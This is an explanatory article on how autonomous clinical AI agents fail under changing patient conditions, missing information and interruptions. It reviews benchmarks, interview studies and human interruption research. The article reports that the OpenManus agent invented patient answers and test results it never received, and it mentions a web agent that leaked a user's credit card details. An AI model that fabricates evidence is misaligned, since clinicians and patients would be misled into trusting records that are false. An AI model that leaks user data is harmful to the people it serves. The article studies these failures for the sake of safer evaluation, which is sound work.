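# How autonomous AI agents fail in healthcare when patients change, information is missing and work is interrupted

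## Clinical AI agents and the conditions that disturb their work

A clinical AI agent is a system that uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, to carry out a care task over several steps. It does this by reading patient data, using other software and taking actions such as ordering a test or messaging a patient. The agent feeds the result of each step back to the model and continues until the task is complete or a person takes over, whereas a language model on its own stops after answering a question. Much of this work runs through the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores patient data and that staff use to place orders, send messages and write notes.

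While an agent is working, patients can get worse, results can go missing, phone calls can interrupt, and two people can need the same nurse. A model that answers medical questions very well can still be a poor basis for an agent under these conditions.

### Following up one blood result

Suppose a routine test shows that a 72-year-old woman with heart failure has a potassium level of 5.9 millimoles per litre. The upper limit of normal is a little over 5. She takes spironolactone, a heart drug that raises potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. The clinic's agent receives the result.

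The agent first reads the earlier potassium values, the latest kidney function and the medication list. Then it plans a repeat sample for the next day and a question to the responsible doctor about pausing the drug, following the clinic's protocol. It acts by placing the order, messaging the patient and sending the doctor the question. The next day it checks whether the laboratory has a sample, what the new value is and whether the doctor has replied. If no sample has arrived, the cycle starts again, perhaps with a phone call. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its observations and actions, together with the accompanying changes in the patient and the record.

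A model that answers one question could have explained what 5.9 means, and a doctor would have read the explanation and decided what to do. With the agent, a mistake in the first step, such as using the wrong patient's kidney function, carries into the plan, the order and the message. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) warns of errors that compound through dependent actions before a human steps in. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) concludes that evaluators have to judge the reliability of the whole integrated system, since the performance of the model alone is no longer enough to establish it.

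Papers on healthcare AI differ on what separates agents from other software. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it has at least one of four properties: it runs in several steps whose results influence later ones, it calls external tools or databases, it keeps memory across steps, or it coordinates several modules with delegated tasks. The survey excludes static prediction and single-turn question answering. This definition is broad, since a single database lookup may be enough to qualify. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* looks for similar capabilities but treats chatbots as borderline cases. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* separates agents from older rule-based automation, which applies fixed logic to structured inputs and cannot handle situations its rules don't cover. For the failures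 discussed here, the important properties are that an agent's results influence its later steps and that it can change something in the patient's care.

### What the agent can and cannot see

An agent's picture of the patient consists of what its queries have returned. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of test tasks in an EHR environment, puts this in mathematical form as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of decisions made without sight of the full situation. Let *s*ₜ be the complete state of the record at step *t*, *a*ₜ the agent's action and *o*ₜ what comes back from it. The agent chooses *a*ₜ from its instruction and the earlier observations *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁. The record then moves to its next state:

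*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Reading the record leaves it unchanged, while writing to it, such as by adding a new prescription, alters it. The agent's choice never depends directly on the state. If the agent does not search for kidney function, its decision cannot take kidney function into account, even if the chart clearly records it.

In this formula, *T* changes the record only in response to the agent's own actions, so the record stays the same while the agent is idle. Modelling a ward would require a further term, *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *e*ₜ), where *e*ₜ covers everything that happens without the agent, such as the laboratory filing a result, a nurse charting a blood pressure or the patient no longer drinking. With that term, an observation can go out of date as soon as the agent has made it. An agent that reads the potassium at nine in the morning and acts at three in the afternoon is relying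 on a six-hour-old value unless it queries again, which the basic loop does not require.

Partial observation hides four different situations, and they call for different responses. In the potassium case:

- The information may be absent. Nobody has measured her kidney function, so the agent has to order the test.
- It may be out of date. There is a kidney result, but it is eight months old and predates the spironolactone.
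- It may be contradictory. The medication list includes spironolactone and the last discharge letter records that a doctor stopped it. Only the patient or a clinician can say which is true.
- Or the agent may merely not have asked for it. A laboratory comment notes that red cells had burst in the tube, which releases potassium and can produce a falsely high value, and the agent never opened the comment.

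Benchmarks have begun to reproduce some of these conditions. *ClinEnv* (2026), built from real hospital admissions, divides the information among four simulated sources, so an agent that doesn't ask the nurse, for example, won't get the blood pressure. The patient can report the complaint and history, the nurse has vital signs, fluid balance and the drugs given, the laboratory returns results for tests that the agent requests by name, and the fourth source holds earlier discharge summaries. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) leaves coded entries and free-text notes unmerged, so the agent has to reconcile them and rebuild the timeline. The agent also has to calculate some information that isn't stored, such as whether a value is rising over a series of measurements.

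Confusing these situations causes harm of its own. An agent that mistakes "I did not look" for "there is none" may order a needless test. Worse, it may write in a note that the patient has no history of kidney disease, and the next reader cannot tell that the search was incomplete. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes that an agent should not be able to close a task when evidence is absent, stale, conflicting or mismatched. For patients on the blood thinner warfarin, it suggests treating the age of the last clotting test as a safety indicator in itself. It treats a missing current value as uncertainty, never as reassurance. Nobody has yet validated these proposals in practice.

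### Four disturbances

Incomplete information is the first disturbance, and it covers all four situations above. The missing information can also be outside the record. The woman with high potassium uses a supermarket salt substitute made of potassium chloride, which an agent won't find by querying the EHR.

Information that was correct when the agent received it can become outdated as the patient changes. Between the first sample and the repeat, she develops vomiting and diarrhoea, her kidneys begin to fail and her potassium rises. By Monday night, the plan to recheck the next day, which was reasonable that morning, has become dangerous. Unsafe persistence means continuing with a plan after new information should have changed it, as the agent does if it keeps to this plan after learning of the vomiting.

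An interruption is an event that breaks into a task before it is finished. For example, while the agent is drafting the message about the repeat sample, the cardiologist tells it to stop a second drug as well. The agent has to deal with the instruction, work out whether it changes the message, and then return to the message and send it. The agent can fail at any of these three steps, and a failure to return to the message and send it is easy to overlook.

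Priorities compete when several patients or tasks need the same time, staff, beds or attention. For example, an agent might have thirty abnormal results in its queue when the clinic has only one nurse available for home visits that afternoon. Handling each result correctly on its own does not determine which patient the nurse should visit.

In real care these disturbances overlap, and an interruption often brings news that a patient's condition has changed. *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* describes an example from emergency medicine, in which someone interrupts a physician's conversation with a heart tracing that shows a patient in the waiting area is having a heart attack. The physician needs that interruption, and an agent needs such interruptions too. Its queries return only what it asks for, so an interruption may be the only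 way it learns of something it did not think to ask about. Shielding the agent from interruptions therefore also blocks information that could correct its work.

### What interruptions do to clinicians

Much of the direct observation of interrupted clinical work comes from Johanna Westbrook's group in Sydney. For *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010), observers watched 98 nurses on six wards of two teaching hospitals prepare and give 4,271 medications to 720 patients. Nurses were interrupted during 53.1% of these administrations. Each interruption was associated with a 12.7% increase in clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. Even without interruption, 25.3% of administrations contained at least one clinical error; with three interruptions, 38.9% did. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruption and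 4.7% with four interruptions. Experienced nurses did no better on clinical errors.

Emergency doctors are interrupted more often. In the emergency department of a 400-bed teaching hospital, observers followed 40 doctors for 210 hours and counted 6.6 interruptions an hour. Doctors spent 12.8% of their time multitasking and did not return to 18.5% of interrupted tasks. Long tasks have more chances to be interrupted, but after a statistical correction for this, interrupted tasks were shorter than uninterrupted ones. Doctors may have been cutting them short to catch up.

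A study of prescribing shows the effect on errors more directly. Observers shadowed 36 emergency physicians for 120 hours at a 440-bed teaching hospital in Sydney, and a pharmacist who had not seen the observations then reviewed the 239 medication orders that 28 of them wrote. Physicians were interrupted 7.9 times an hour overall and 9.4 times an hour while prescribing. The rate of clinical errors, such as choosing a drug that does not suit the patient's disease, was 2.82 times as high when an interruption occurred (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 6.49). The interval is wide because there were only 27 clinical errors, of which 11 were rated moderate in severity and 16 minor or insignificant. Procedural errors, such as leaving out a unit, did not increase detectably with interruptions, but their rate rose by 86% when physicians multitasked.

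Interruption rates vary considerably between settings. *Emergency department physicians' distribution of time in the fast paced-workflow* reports 4.0 interruptions an hour. A review cited in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* gives averages from 0.3 to 13.9 an hour across clinical settings, with up to 20 in emergency departments.

It is harder to say whether the interruptions cause the errors, because a hectic hour produces both, and the experiments mostly give no simple answer. The three reported in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* found no effect. In the heart-tracing simulation, switching tasks was not associated with how accurately physicians read the tracing. *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* reported a randomised trial on medication rounds, but interruption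 rates did not differ significantly between the groups (15.0% with the vests, 20.8% without), so the trial could hardly test the effect of fewer interruptions. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* (Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues, 2026) found 19 eligible studies of emergency departments. Only one directly examined task errors, and none of the evidence established that distraction harms patients.

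The association with errors is fairly convincing for giving and prescribing medicines, but weak for diagnostic thinking. The dropped tasks are perhaps the most useful finding for designing tests of agents, since a count of completed work would not include them.

### Why the human figures do not transfer

An agent's error rate cannot simply be multiplied by 2.82, because the human figures have human causes. In the Sydney prescribing observations, physicians who scored ten points higher on a 75-point working memory test had a 19% lower error rate. Clinical errors were more than 15 times as frequent among physicians who had slept less than their average, though this estimate is very uncertain. An agent does not lose sleep or tire during a shift, and it may hold the interrupted task word for word in its context, the stretch of text that the model can process at one time.

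But the context causes its own problems. After two hundred messages and search results, the agent can lose track of unfinished work. A half-written message to the patient is still there, far back, but nothing prompts the model to finish it. The context may also contain both this morning's and this afternoon's potassium results, with nothing marking the first as out of date. And one agent may serve hundreds of patients, so a flaw in how it resumes work will recur across all of them, whereas an exhausted doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients.

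Agents could also differ from clinicians in how they recover from errors. In *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, nurses corrected 68.35% of their errors themselves. An agent that checks its work against the same outdated reading it acted on will find no error. Experiments on agents are therefore needed to determine whether they perform better or worse than clinicians when their work is disturbed, and the human studies can guide which disturbances to introduce and what to measure.

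### What agents do in healthcare in late 2026

Most AI agents in healthcare do administrative work. They schedule appointments, answer billing questions, draft documentation, suggest codes for insurance claims and prepare requests for insurer approval. Clinical uses span the whole course of care, from taking a patient's history to follow-up after surgery, but Xu, Ko and Kvedar found that most of the agents they catalogued had no peer-reviewed evaluation.

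American hospital executives gave much the same account in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents*, from February 2026. Their agents sorted IT tickets, rescheduled appointments and contested denied claims. HonorHealth in Arizona used agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but had not yet extended them beyond those departments. Mass General Brigham in Somerville, Massachusetts, had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. Becker's Hospital Review's *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI* summarises a survey of senior executives by Microsoft and the Health Management Academy, which found 43% piloting or testing agents and 3% with agents in live workflows. Microsoft sells such systems, so it had little reason to understate the 3% figure. Later in the year, Liu and Liu still described real-world use as early and mostly administrative.

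These accounts are no more exact than "mostly", and clerical and clinical work overlap anyway. An agent that reschedules a repeat blood test is doing clerical work, but the new date affects how soon anyone sees the patient's next potassium result.

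## What reviews and interviews show has been tested, and why so little

Researchers have tested clinical agents many times, mostly on cases that stay the same while the agent works. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) scored 49 papers on healthcare agents for 29 features. One was event-triggered activation, in which the agent watches for outside signals, such as a new laboratory result, and starts work without anyone prompting it. Three of the 49 agents had this fully, one had it partly and 45 lacked it. Most of these agents would learn of the woman's second potassium result only if somebody told them or they happened to query the record again.

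### How the reviewers scored 49 papers

The reviewers searched five databases, including PubMed and Google Scholar, and had 137 articles after a first filter. They kept those that dealt with healthcare, put a language model in charge of the agent and appeared between October 2023 and June 2025. They then rated each feature in each paper as fully implemented, partial or absent. A feature was fully implemented if the paper set out explicit procedures and demonstrated it from end to end, and partial if the paper only implied it or showed it only in simulation. A claim with no procedure or evaluation behind it counted as absent.

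These are the scores from Vatsal and colleagues that bear most on changing conditions, with their score for testing in the last row:

| Feature | What a full score required | Papers with a full score, of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Event-triggered activation | Outside signals start the agent's work in real time | 3 |
| Error recovery | The agent detects failures, retries and has a fallback procedure | 2 |
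| Human in the loop | A person can approve or redirect the agent during a run | 6 |
| Updating and forgetting | The agent takes in new evidence and discards outdated knowledge | 1 |
| Drift detection | The agent monitors its incoming data for shifts and corrects for them | 0 |
| Benchmarking or simulation | The paper uses a substantial benchmark or a realistic simulation | 39 |

Thirty-nine papers scored fully on benchmarking, so the field did have tests. But few of the agents could react to an outside event, which left little for a test of that reaction to measure.

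In this scheme, drift means a change in the whole stream of cases, such as an older patient population or a new guideline, so the zero for drift is not evidence of how an agent copes when one patient starts vomiting. The human-in-the-loop score is more relevant to interruptions, since it would cover a cardiologist who changes the instruction halfway through a task. Forty-two papers made no provision for that. About 43% of the papers scored fully for conversation, which required that a dialogue could resume after a break. This requirement concerns the agent's design, so a paper could meet it without measuring what the agent lost when a conversation was interrupted.

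### What a missing capability proves

These scores cover papers and not production systems, which the reviewers left out, so they don't reflect alerts that a company may have added to its agent but no paper mentions. The reviewers also left out papers whose only contribution was a dataset, which could have excluded a new benchmark with many interruptions.

The scoring also involved judgement. Vatsal and colleagues call the labels decision aids that overlap somewhat, and they do not report how often two reviewers agreed on a label. One of the three agents with a full score for event-triggered activation, Agent Hospital, works inside a simulated hospital, which under the reviewers' own rule should normally have earned it a partial score.

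The 45 absences still support the narrower conclusion that a paper describing no way for an outside event to reach its agent almost certainly contains no test of how the agent responds to one. It is unknown whether the agent would have responded well.

### Where researchers test agents and what they measure

Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, reviewed where agents were tested and which outcomes were measured. They searched four databases for work from January 2015 to 7 December 2025, screened 1,018 unique records and included 43 studies, most of them from 2025. (Their counts by year add up to 44, so there is a small error somewhere.) Most evaluations took place in simulated environments or laboratory studies, with few clinical pilots or deployments. Studies usually measured efficiency and diagnostic accuracy, and rarely reported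 clinical outcomes or safety.

This was a scoping review, which maps a field without judging the quality of each study, so it did not assess whether the few safety results are sound. Its category of simulated environments is also broad enough to include both a fixed exam case acted out by a chatbot and a simulated ward that changes by the hour. The review therefore doesn't show how many researchers tested their agents with changing patients, missing information or interrupted work.

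The two reviews seem to conflict on how common self-correction is. Njei and colleagues found it at the core of every type of agent, while only two of the 49 papers in the other review received full marks for error recovery. This is partly because Njei and colleagues included only systems with a self-correcting loop. Their examples are also mostly agents that debate a draft answer with each other or repair code that failed to run, whereas error recovery in the other review includes stopping a malformed order and holding back changes to the chart until a check succeeds. An agent that can refine its diagnosis through debate may still have no procedure for an order that went to the wrong laboratory.

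In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly typical test. Their main agent, OpenManus, is open-source software that gives a language model, in this case Meta's Llama 4, tools such as web search. In AgentClinic, one of three benchmarks they used, the agent questions a simulated patient, requests test results and must name a diagnosis within 20 turns. The facts of the case don't change during those turns. On 214 cases taken from medical exam questions, the best version of the agent diagnosed 60.3% correctly, against 51.4% for Llama 4 alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. On 200 cases from real hospital admissions, no version got more than 28.0% right.

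Even in these fixed cases, OpenManus invented missing information. It would ask the patient a question and then reason as if it had received an answer, or produce a test result that it had never requested. The original version did this in 208 of the 214 exam cases, and in 149 of them at least one invention got past the safeguards. A version with better instructions and more use of tools reduced that number to 77. Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between affected and unaffected cases, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the fault. Liu and colleagues suggest that the inventions may have prompted the agent to gather more information. In the potassium case, such an agent could invent the patient's answer and decide that she has no vomiting.

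Liu and his co-authors acknowledge that their benchmarks leave out evolving symptoms, incomplete or contradictory information and the long-term course of a disease. They think the scores may overestimate how reliable the agents would be in less orderly settings. That seems right, though the size of the overestimate is unknown.

### What developers and clinicians said

In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States who had first-hand experience with AI in healthcare. The interviews ran from August to December 2025, and the group included AI researchers, physicians, students, the head of a start-up and a nurse practitioner. The sample leaned towards technical people at universities, academic hospitals and companies, and included few front-line clinicians with little exposure to AI.

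Participants criticised current evaluation as too static. An AI safety researcher wanted longer interactions in changing settings instead of tests that cover a tiny corner of a scenario. A professor of biomedical engineering said that one agent may have to weigh decades of records while another has to decide instantly, and that most current agents don't account for this difference. A professor of medicine said that an error rate tolerable in primary care, where follow-up allows correction, would be unacceptable in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible.

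The researchers present the neglect of time as a recurring theme, but they quote only these three participants on it. The three offer informed opinions about how to test, and none describes watching an agent fail over months. Some other remarks come from experience. For example, the professor of medicine had repeatedly asked a system of several agents which clinical trials the same patient was eligible for, and it sometimes named four trials and sometimes none.

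Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis, mostly by the same team, of how people evaluate AI agents in general. It found that 83% of evaluations measured technical correctness and 5% examined behaviour over time. These figures fit what the interviewees said, but they don't count healthcare separately.

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 nurses and 11 physicians in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. Each participant first received a standard briefing that defined agentic AI. Their comments about agents were largely expectations, though some had experience with simpler AI tools. They hoped for less paperwork but also expected new work in its place, such as checking and correcting what the agent had entered and handling the cases it could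 not.

One nurse expected never to be fully "done", because the system would keep running in the background after she finished her own tasks. Several participants worried that constant monitoring would fragment their attention if agents ran in several workflows at once. If they are right, agents will interrupt the clinicians who supervise them, and a test of the agent alone will not detect that. But Mache and colleagues recorded expectations, so the interviews are better evidence for what to measure than for how agents behave.

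### Why so few tests disturb the agent

Some reasons for the shortage come directly from the interviews and studies. Others are inferences from how the tests work, and neither the reviews nor the interviews establish which reason matters most.

#### Reasons the sources state

Few agents in care act with much autonomy. Nearly every participant in the American interviews said that current systems need continuing human oversight, and one researcher called them "0% autonomous". This probably limits testing, though the link is partly inferred, because a developer has little reason to examine how an agent copes alone overnight if a doctor approves every step. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that evaluators should assess systems under the supervision they will have in practice. In 42 of the 49 papers reviewed, nobody could step in during a run, which suggests that researchers seldom do this.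 Published tests therefore usually give agents more independence than hospitals do, and they don't show whether a doctor who has read dozens of an agent's messages that day would notice a wrong one.

Clinical grading is difficult, as the interviews show. One participant said that clinical judgement varies with specialty, context and tolerance for risk, which makes it hard to collect agreed correct answers. The head of the start-up relied on a small group of physicians to try each new release. The professor of medicine doubted that people in the field knew which measures mattered. The interviewees did not estimate the cost of grading, but it can take considerable work. To find the invented answers, Liu and colleagues compared the agent's reasoning and dialogue with patient records by hand, covering three versions of the agent on two sets of cases, or more than 1,200 runs. A disturbed run would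 probably take longer to grade, because the right action depends on what the agent could have known at each moment.

Some products are also closed to this kind of testing. Liu and his co-authors could not connect Manus, a commercial agent, to AgentClinic. They had to enter questions through Manus's public website, so they did not test it on the interactive cases. An outside researcher trying to interrupt such a product halfway through a task would face the same obstacle.

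#### Reasons inferred from how the tests work

A patient's record contains only what followed the care that was given. Suppose the doctor stopped the woman's spironolactone on Monday and her potassium had fallen by Wednesday. If an agent working through her record continues the drug instead, the record doesn't show what her potassium would have been on Wednesday. Replaying the real value would credit the agent with the effect of the doctor's decision. In the notation used earlier, the record is a single sequence of states *s*₁, *s*₂, … produced by the clinicians' actions, so once the agent chooses a different *a*ₜ, the next state is unknown.

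Researchers can avoid the problem by asking for something that the agent's actions cannot change, such as the diagnosis. That may be one reason so many tests stop at diagnosis. Newer tests that use real records, such as ClinEnv and PhysicianBench, are still limited by what a record can show.

A simulator can supply the missing Wednesday value, but somebody then has to show that the value is realistic. A simulated patient with high potassium has to respond plausibly to each drug, dose and hour of delay. If she deteriorates too slowly, a dangerous delay will look safe. Checking that the software runs correctly is much easier. Liu and his co-authors confirmed that their installation of OpenManus scored 48% on another benchmark, close to the published 50%. That check is useful, but it does not show that a simulated patient behaves like a real one. In AgentClinic, another language model, GPT-4o-mini,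 plays the patient, so its answers need checking too.

Events also make runs hard to repeat. In the exam cases, Llama 4 alone took 32.2 seconds per case on average, while the version of OpenManus that used tools most took 68.9. If a new laboratory result arrived after 50 seconds, the model alone would usually have finished, but the agent would still be working. Delivering the result at a fixed turn only partly solves this. The original OpenManus needed 6.5 exchanges on average to reach a diagnosis and the tool-using version 9.2, so the two would be at different stages of their work by the seventh exchange. The same agent can also behave differently from one run to the next, as the professor of medicine found with the clinical trials. A fair comparison therefore needs many runs with events at different moments, and each extra run adds grading work.

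It would be unethical to disrupt real care to test an agent, for example by hiding a patient's blood result or staging a second emergency. Researchers can instead observe disruptions that happen anyway, as Westbrook's group did with nurses and doctors. They could also run an agent silently alongside ordinary care, without anyone carrying out its orders. That protects patients, but as with records, nobody sees what the agent's choice would have led to when it disagrees with the doctor.

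Long studies may also outlast the model they test. A benchmark can be rerun on a new model within days, but a study of six months of follow-up care takes six months each time. Aránguiz Dias and her co-authors caution that the systems their participants described may have changed since the interviews, which ended in December 2025. A hospital might reasonably doubt that results for a retired model apply to its successor. The replacement of models is a weaker excuse for not designing such tests, though, because a well-made sequence of events can be reused with the next model.

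Finally, single scores are easier to compare and probably easier to publish. The interviewees criticised evaluations that focus on benchmark performance, but the link to publishing is an inference. One number can hide serious differences in behaviour. Aránguiz Dias and her co-authors describe a benchmark for web agents that gave zero both to an agent that declined to answer and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. A clinical benchmark could likewise give the same score to an agent that stops and calls a nurse and to one that carries on with the wrong dose, if neither completes the task.

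### What changed during 2026

The two reviews support the claim that few studies exist only up to 2025, because the 49 papers end in June of that year and the search for the scoping review ended in December. By October 2026, ClinEnv and CliniCARE-Bench had tested agents on missing and conflicting information. The Clinical Environment Simulator now places agents in an emergency department shift with competing patients, and Async-RBench interrupts agents during their work.

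However, some recent work still uses fixed cases, such as the OpenManus study from February 2026, so readers can't tell from a paper's date alone whether anything in its cases changed.

Few tests still combine several disturbances and follow the consequences for weeks. For the woman with high potassium, such a test would have to continue past the first order to a missed blood sample, a bout of vomiting and a result that arrives while the agent is busy with someone else. It would also need a clinician who can step in and a measure of whether the agent returned to her case afterwards. Few studies measure safety in real care, either. Those results have to come from hospitals that use agents and record what happens to the patients, so a better simulator can't supply them.

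## Experiments on real patient records with information withheld

Software can turn a past hospital admission into a test by replaying it and withholding each piece of information until the agent asks for it. The agent acts as the doctor, starting with little or no information. It requests a blood pressure or a test result, receives whatever the record contains, and commits to a decision. The software then compares that decision with what the clinicians did, or with a rubric that physicians have checked. In a replay of the potassium case, the agent would start with the value of 5.9 and would have to ask for the woman's kidney function and drug list, which an exam question would have provided at the start.

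Hager and colleagues published an early example, the MIMIC-CDM benchmark, in 2024. They built it from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from one American academic medical centre. The models had to request physical examinations, laboratory tests and scans before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. According to *CliniCARE-Bench*, the team tested only open-access models of the Llama 2 generation, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

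### Replaying an admission in stages

*ClinEnv* draws on the same database. To build a case, a language model reads the discharge note, lists the attending doctor's decisions and finds each one in the timeline of the admission. Software cuts the timeline just before each decision, so the agent can ask about everything up to that point but cannot see what the doctor did next. In a final stage, which runs to discharge, the agent must give the diagnoses. The developers cut 3,509 admissions into 9,297 decision stages, which contain 26,043 recorded decisions. Of these, 72% are diagnoses, 21% medications and 7% procedures.

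At each stage the agent can question four sources simulated by GPT-5.4-mini: the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and earlier discharge summaries. It can ask one question per turn, for at most 60 turns.

In one admission, a woman with coronary artery disease came in with a month of chest pain and fatigue and had received two units of blood for anaemia. GPT-5.4 asked about her symptoms and ordered a blood count, which showed low haemoglobin and small red cells. It asked about signs of bleeding, then proposed an endoscopy of the upper gut, as her doctors had. At the second stage, her doctors had started ferrous gluconate, an iron tablet. The agent chose ferrous sulfate, a closely related iron salt, and received most of the credit.

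The same case also shows weaknesses of the method. At both stages the agent ordered iron studies, a standard way to confirm iron deficiency, and both times the laboratory replied that no result existed. A replay has no result for a test that the real doctors never ordered, and the benchmark counts such an order as waste. The agent also asked whether the endoscopy had taken place. It had, but the simulated patient didn't think so and the simulated nurse found no record of it. The benchmark introduced this error, though real patients and nurses can be wrong too.

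### What a score of 0.31 means

ClinEnv scores decisions with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines precision, the share of the agent's submissions that are right, with recall, the share of the doctors' decisions that the agent found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so an agent cannot score well by submitting a long list of guesses. ClinEnv also prevents long lists by giving the agent the number of decisions of each kind to submit. This makes precision and recall equal, so F1 is the average credit per decision.

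An exact drug match earns 1 point, a drug from the same chemical subgroup earns 0.8, and one from the same therapeutic group earns 0.3. Starting a drug that the doctors stopped earns nothing. If the doctors started two drugs and the agent matched one exactly and the other only by therapeutic group, it would score (1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.65.

These are the average scores of the seven models that the *ClinEnv* team tested, with two measures of how they gathered information:

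| Model | All stages | Diagnosis stages | Management stages | Key facts obtained | Laboratory orders for unavailable tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 43% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 21% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 33% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 18% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 14% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 21% | 60% |
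| Gemma-3-12B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 14% | 66% |

Every model did far better at naming the patient's conditions than at choosing medications and procedures. Medications were the hardest. The models chose the right kind of action (start, stop, switch or adjust) for 53% to 73% of medication decisions, but no model's overall medication score exceeded about 0.10.

The gap between 0.51 and 0.17 probably overstates the difference in ability. The diagnosis stage comes last, when the agent can ask about the whole admission, and the most common diagnoses are chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, which a patient can report. The recorded medication may be only one of several suitable choices. In one case, a patient with an enlarging cyst of the pancreas had severe abdominal pain and could not eat. The agent proposed hydromorphone, a strong painkiller, and scored zero because the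 recorded decision was to start intravenous fluids. Pain relief is sensible for someone in severe pain, although it does not replace fluids for a patient who cannot eat.

A reasonable alternative may count as a miss, as *ClinEnv* acknowledges, so 0.17 is not the share of management decisions that were safe. The paper argues that this does not affect comparisons between models on the same cases, which is largely true. It reports no scores for doctors on these cases, so it is unclear how far 0.31 is below a competent physician's score.

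### More questions and worse decisions

Excluding the closing diagnosis stage, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.21 at the first management stage to below 0.03 by the fourth. Over the same stages, it went from asking about four questions per stage to more than fifty, but the share of key facts it obtained stayed near 45%. Most of the extra questions were redundant.

The agent's earlier mistakes cannot explain this decline. After each stage, ClinEnv deletes the agent's decisions and tells it what the doctors did, so a wrong drug at the first stage has no consequences at the second. The decline may occur because the record grows or because later decisions are harder to guess. In the anaemia case, the third recorded decision was to start tramadol for rib pain, but the medication records already listed tramadol at the first stage. An agent that remembered this would have had good reason not to start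 it.

*ClinEnv* concludes that clinical reasoning, rather than access to information, limits these models. Its main evidence is that, across stages, the share of key facts obtained was almost unrelated to the decision score (a correlation of 0.08). This evidence is weaker than it seems because the measure weights all key facts equally. GPT-5.4 obtained 89% of the facts held by the nurse but only 25% of those held by the laboratory, so it could know nearly every vital sign and still lack the laboratory result that decided the treatment. Across the seven models, those that obtained more facts did make better decisions (a correlation of 0.87), but seven is a small sample and the stronger models may simply be better at both.

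A more direct test would give the same model the complete record. ClinEnv has a mode for this, but its published scores come from agents that had to ask for information. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tests each model in three ways. The model first answers in one step with the full record, then works through the same material as an agent, and finally has to fetch the evidence itself with 13 tools. The difference between the last two scores measures how much having to search lowers performance.

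### Carrying out a consultation in the record

In *PhysicianBench* the agent also has to act on its decisions by creating orders, referrals and messages in a working EHR. Its 100 tasks come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a question and a specialist reads the chart and answers it. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks. The developers kept the real structure and history of the records but altered dates, laboratory values and some diagnoses to protect patients' privacy.

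The agent has 14 tools: nine for searching the record, four for creating entries and one for writing files. The developers divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, or between six and seven per task. A checkpoint might require the agent to find a particular result, calculate a stroke-risk score correctly, order a drug at the right dose or write a note with no unsafe advice. Computer code grades some checkpoints by inspecting the record, and an LLM judge (a language model with a written rubric) grades others.

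An agent solves a task only if it passes every checkpoint. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, did so in 46.3% of single runs (pass@1). Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%, and the best open-source model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, reached 18.7%. Under this scoring, an agent can fail a task after doing most of it well. If checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would solve about 46% of tasks. They are not independent, because one early mistake can spoil several later steps. In many of the reasoning failures, the agent was on the right track but omitted a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

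Searching more helped some models. On the tasks where GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, it made many more tool calls and its answers matched the patient record more closely. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, said one patient was not taking a stomach-acid drug that the record listed. But Kimi-K2.6 made slightly more calls per task than GPT-5.5 and solved only 17.0% of tasks, so the number of searches does not reliably indicate their quality.

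### The same task three times

An agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time, so *PhysicianBench* ran each task three times and reported pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs. GPT-5.5 scored 28.0%.

This may look like bad luck catching up with an agent that succeeds about half the time, but the arithmetic points elsewhere. If every task had the same 46.3% chance of success and the runs were independent, the agent would solve a task three times in a row with a probability of

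0.463³ ≈ 0.10

If GPT-5.5 had the same 46.3% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 10 of the 100 tasks on all three attempts, but it solved 28. It would also have solved about 85% of tasks at least once (1 − 0.537³ ≈ 0.85), but the reported estimate is 57.4%. The failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, with GPT-5.5 solving some reliably and failing roughly four in ten every time.

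GPT-5.5 succeeded in about one in four attempts at the 72 tasks it did not always solve. Its pass@1 of 46.3% corresponds to 139 successes in 300 runs. The 28 tasks it always solved account for 84 of these, which leaves 55 successes in 216 attempts at the others.

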